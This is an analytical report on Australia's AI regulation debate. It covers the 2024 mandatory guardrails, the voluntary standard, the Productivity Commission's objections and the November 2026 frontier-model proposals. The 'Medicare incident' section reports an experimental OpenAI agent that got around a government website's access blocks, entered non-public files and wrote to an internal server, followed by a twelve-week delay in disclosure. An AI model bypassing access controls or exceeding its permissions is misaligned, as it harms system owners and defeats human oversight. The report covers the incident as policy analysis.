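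## The dispute over mandatory rules for AI

The measure helped to prepare ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which Husic released in a proposals paper on 5 September 2024. They never became a bill. The government dropped them in December 2025 and chose to rely on existing law instead. In November 2026 it promised different rules for the companies that build the most advanced models, but Parliament had not passed these by the start of December 2026.

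### What the 2024 paper proposed

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the guardrails as preventative, with duties for those who develop high-risk AI and those who deploy it. MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI* reproduces the list. In plain words, an organisation would have had to:

1. make named people accountable for complying, and publish how this works;
2. identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
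3. protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before use and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee it and step in;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or produces what they are seeing;
7. give the people it affects a way to challenge the outcome;
8. share information with other firms in the supply chain so that they can deal with risks;
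9. keep records that let an outsider check compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that the system meets the other guardrails.

The paper defined high-risk AI by principles instead of a list of uses. An organisation would have assessed whether a system's intended and foreseeable uses could harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or harm groups or society more widely. It would also have considered how severe and widespread the harm could be.

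This test doesn't work well for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The paper therefore proposed to cover these models whatever their use, and asked whether the guardrails should apply to all of them or only to those with particular signs of risk. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia asked for more clarity on both definitions. The request was fair because principles, though they can cover unforeseen uses, leave each organisation to work out whether the law applies to it.

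The government set out three ways to make the guardrails law. It could write them into existing laws one area at a time, pass a framework Act that defined them once and then amend other laws to apply them, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI* compared the third option to the European Union's AI law. The choice was mostly between speed and consistency. Amending one law at a time could start sooner, but might give a bank and a hospital different duties for similar software.

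### The voluntary standard

On the same day, the government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard so that firms could act before any law required them to. Corrs Chambers Westgarth called the two documents closely aligned in *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*. Nine of the ten guardrails were essentially the same, but the tenth in the voluntary version asked firms to consult the people their systems affect instead of carrying out conformity assessments.

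In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the standard with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which reduced the ten guardrails to six practices: deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and keeping humans in control. The new guidance is shorter and probably easier for a small firm to follow, but it is still voluntary. Some firms had adopted the earlier standard to prepare for the law, but within two months of the new guidance the government no longer planned to introduce it.

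### What an employer would have had to do

Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs would very likely have counted as high-risk, because a biased ranking can shut people out of work on grounds such as sex or race.

Suppose also that the developer trained the software on the company's past hires, and that the software marks down anyone with a long career break, which affects more women than men. The developer would have had to check the training data, test the rankings for differences between groups and tell the employer about known weaknesses. The employer would have had to put someone in charge of the system, tell applicants about it, let a recruiter overrule it, keep records and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result.

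Australian law already prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination of this kind. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination and complain, and few people who get a standard rejection email know that software ranked them. The guardrails would have required the developer and the employer to check for discrimination before anyone complained.

### The case for mandatory rules

Husic appealed to public trust in arguing for mandatory rules, saying in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources release that Australians knew AI could do great things but wanted "protections in place". Toby Walsh's warning about repeating the mistakes of social media also supported this kind of regulation.

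The submissions focused more on the law itself. The government had published 275 of them by 17 October 2024 (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that neither Australia's laws nor its enforcement systems were fit for purpose. The Law Council of Australia (2024) was more cautious, writing in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* that current law "may not" adequately remedy some harms. In November 2024 a Senate committee on AI adoption went further and recommended a dedicated Act for high-risk uses across the economy.

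These opinions are informed, since lawyers are well placed to judge whether a law has a gap. But they don't show how often a gap leaves people unprotected, or whether a small amendment would work as well as ten new duties.

### The Productivity Commission's case against

The most influential opposition came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, an interim report of August 2025, it urged the government to pause work on the guardrails until reviews of gaps in existing law were complete. The Commission reasoned that most harms from AI are familiar, such as discrimination or misleading conduct, and that laws against them apply whatever technology is involved. It accepted AI-specific law only as a last resort, where the government could neither adapt existing law nor write a technology-neutral rule. The final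 report in December kept that order of preference.

The Commission also estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade. It drew on published studies, whose results vary widely, and judged that AI would probably raise multifactor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by more than 2.3 per cent over ten years. It translated this into about 4.3 per cent higher labour productivity. Since $116 billion is roughly 4.3 per cent of Australia's annual output, the figure seems to be how much larger annual output could be by the end of the decade.

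The $116 billion is an estimate of the gain from AI, not of what the guardrails would cost. The Commission did not calculate how much use of AI the rules would prevent or delay, which is needed to estimate that cost. If the rules reduced the gain by 1 per cent, the loss would be about $1.2 billion. If Husic was right that protections would make people more willing to use AI, the rules could increase the gain instead. Because the estimated gain is so large, even a small effect on adoption would matter, but the estimate can't be used to tell whether the rules would increase or reduce adoption.

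### The National AI Plan

The government's National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, took a position close to the Commission's and contained no mandatory guardrails. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, promised to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed", which left room for new rules but dropped the common set of duties. The government's April 2026 reply to the Senate committee repeated this approach, relying on the "ongoing review and adaptation of laws".

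Charlton defended this by arguing that AI would appear in every field, so each existing agency should be responsible for it in its own field. The agencies have the advantage of already knowing their fields. In the hiring example, the bodies that handle discrimination complaints understand what unfair treatment looks like.

The argument is weaker for companies that build the underlying models. One model may be used in hiring software, a hospital system and a bank's chatbot, and none of the agencies responsible for those fields clearly has authority over the company that trained it. An agency can examine the product used in its field, but it may have no power to ask how the developer tested or secured the model.

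The government had begun to change course by July 2026. According to *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026), some in the Labor Party wanted to minimise regulation and offer legal exemptions to attract frontier companies, while others wanted much tighter control. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese settled on a combination of investment and regulation, which he set out in a speech on 15 July, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026). On the same day, his department opened an Office of AI to design and legislate national AI standards.

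SBS News called this a shift from the government's light-touch approach. The plans it reported were mostly about data centres, which would have to pay for new power generation and extra water, but they also included standards for education, workplace rights and productivity. Within a week, a group of ministers followed with a list of safety priorities that included a digital duty of care and work on AI in the workplace (Fraser, 2026). So the government was already planning mandatory standards when it learned of the incident that led to the safety regulator.

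### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files at the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with data on health spending. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without all the safeguards of its public products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent got around the site's access blocks and also wrote files to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

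OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed medical records, and Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information. The delay in reporting was more troubling. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks later, by writing to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Another five days passed before Services Australia, which runs the site, told the national cyber security centre.

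The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the government's preparedness. The review's *Terms of Reference* included assessing whether current offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter such incidents. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November.

### The November 2026 proposals

The same day, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties", in the words that Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) quoted. The official release is titled "New Australian AI safety and security protections". As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, summarised the six new standards, AI companies would have to:

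- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the technology and the rules change.

Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the government expected legislation in early 2027. Some headlines nonetheless suggested that Australia had already legislated. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute. This would presumably provide a way to enforce the institute's findings, which they now lack.

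| | Guardrails of September 2024 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Frontier AI developers |
| Which systems | High-risk uses and general-purpose models | Frontier models, including during development |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessments | Independent evaluations |
| Rights for people affected | Notice and a way to challenge outcomes | None among the six standards |
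| Penalties | Not set | "Significant", with amounts not yet specified |
| Status | Dropped in December 2025 | Announced, not yet law |

The review also recommended that agencies consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The government can accept this recommendation without committing to create a new offence.

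The new proposals are narrower than the 2024 guardrails in most respects, but they apply earlier in development. That matters because the Medicare agent was an internal model that no one had deployed as a product in Australia, and it is unclear whether the guardrails would have covered it. Enforcement will be harder because the companies mostly train their models overseas.

The six standards would change very little for the employer screening job applicants. They would apply to the company that built the underlying model, if it was a frontier model, but not to the employer or a small software vendor. Separate privacy rules that take effect on 10 December 2026 offer some protection by requiring many organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use automated decisions that significantly affect people. These rules cover a small part of the sixth guardrail but do not give a rejected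 applicant the right to challenge the result.

OpenAI said that it would work with the government on the bill. Academics at Monash University welcomed the proposals but thought them incomplete. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), the software researcher Chetan Arora pointed out that the government learns of a breach through reporting only after it has happened. Arora wanted written limits on what each agent may do unsupervised, and a rule that an agent must stop when a system denies it access. Such a rule would have applied directly to the Medicare agent, although a company would still have to solve the technical problem of making a model follow it reliably.

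### Gaps, costs and who should carry the duties

The evidence on whether existing law has gaps now differs by kind of AI. The Medicare incident is strong evidence of a gap for frontier developers, because a company's agent entered a government system, the company took twelve weeks to disclose this, and the government responded by proposing a reporting duty. For everyday uses, the evidence supports the Commission's position somewhat more. The Treasury's review of consumer law, funded by the 2024 measure, concluded in October 2025 that the law could broadly deal with AI but could be clarified. However, even a law that is adequate on paper can fail people who never find out that AI harmed them, and a review of the legal text is not designed to detect such failures.

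There is much less evidence on compliance costs. The $116 billion figure concerns AI's possible benefits, and the overlap with the voluntary standard suggests only that firms already following it would have had less left to do. A useful estimate would require counting the organisations covered and pricing the tests, records and assessments for each. The November proposals should cost less in total because they cover far fewer companies, and those companies already employ safety and security staff. The guardrails could have applied to any employer that bought a CV-ranking tool, so the Commission's concern about cost was a stronger objection to them.

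Whether duties should fall on developers or users depends largely on who can prevent the harm. Only OpenAI could have restricted its experimental agent or reported the breach promptly. An Australian employer can't retrain a model built overseas, but it decides whether to use one for hiring, and only it can ensure that a person reviews rejected applications. Geoff Webb, another of the Monash academics, argued that both creators and deployers should be legally responsible for what their systems do. The 2024 guardrails divided duties between the two in roughly this way. The 2026 proposals cover developers and leave employers subject to discrimination, privacy and workplace law.
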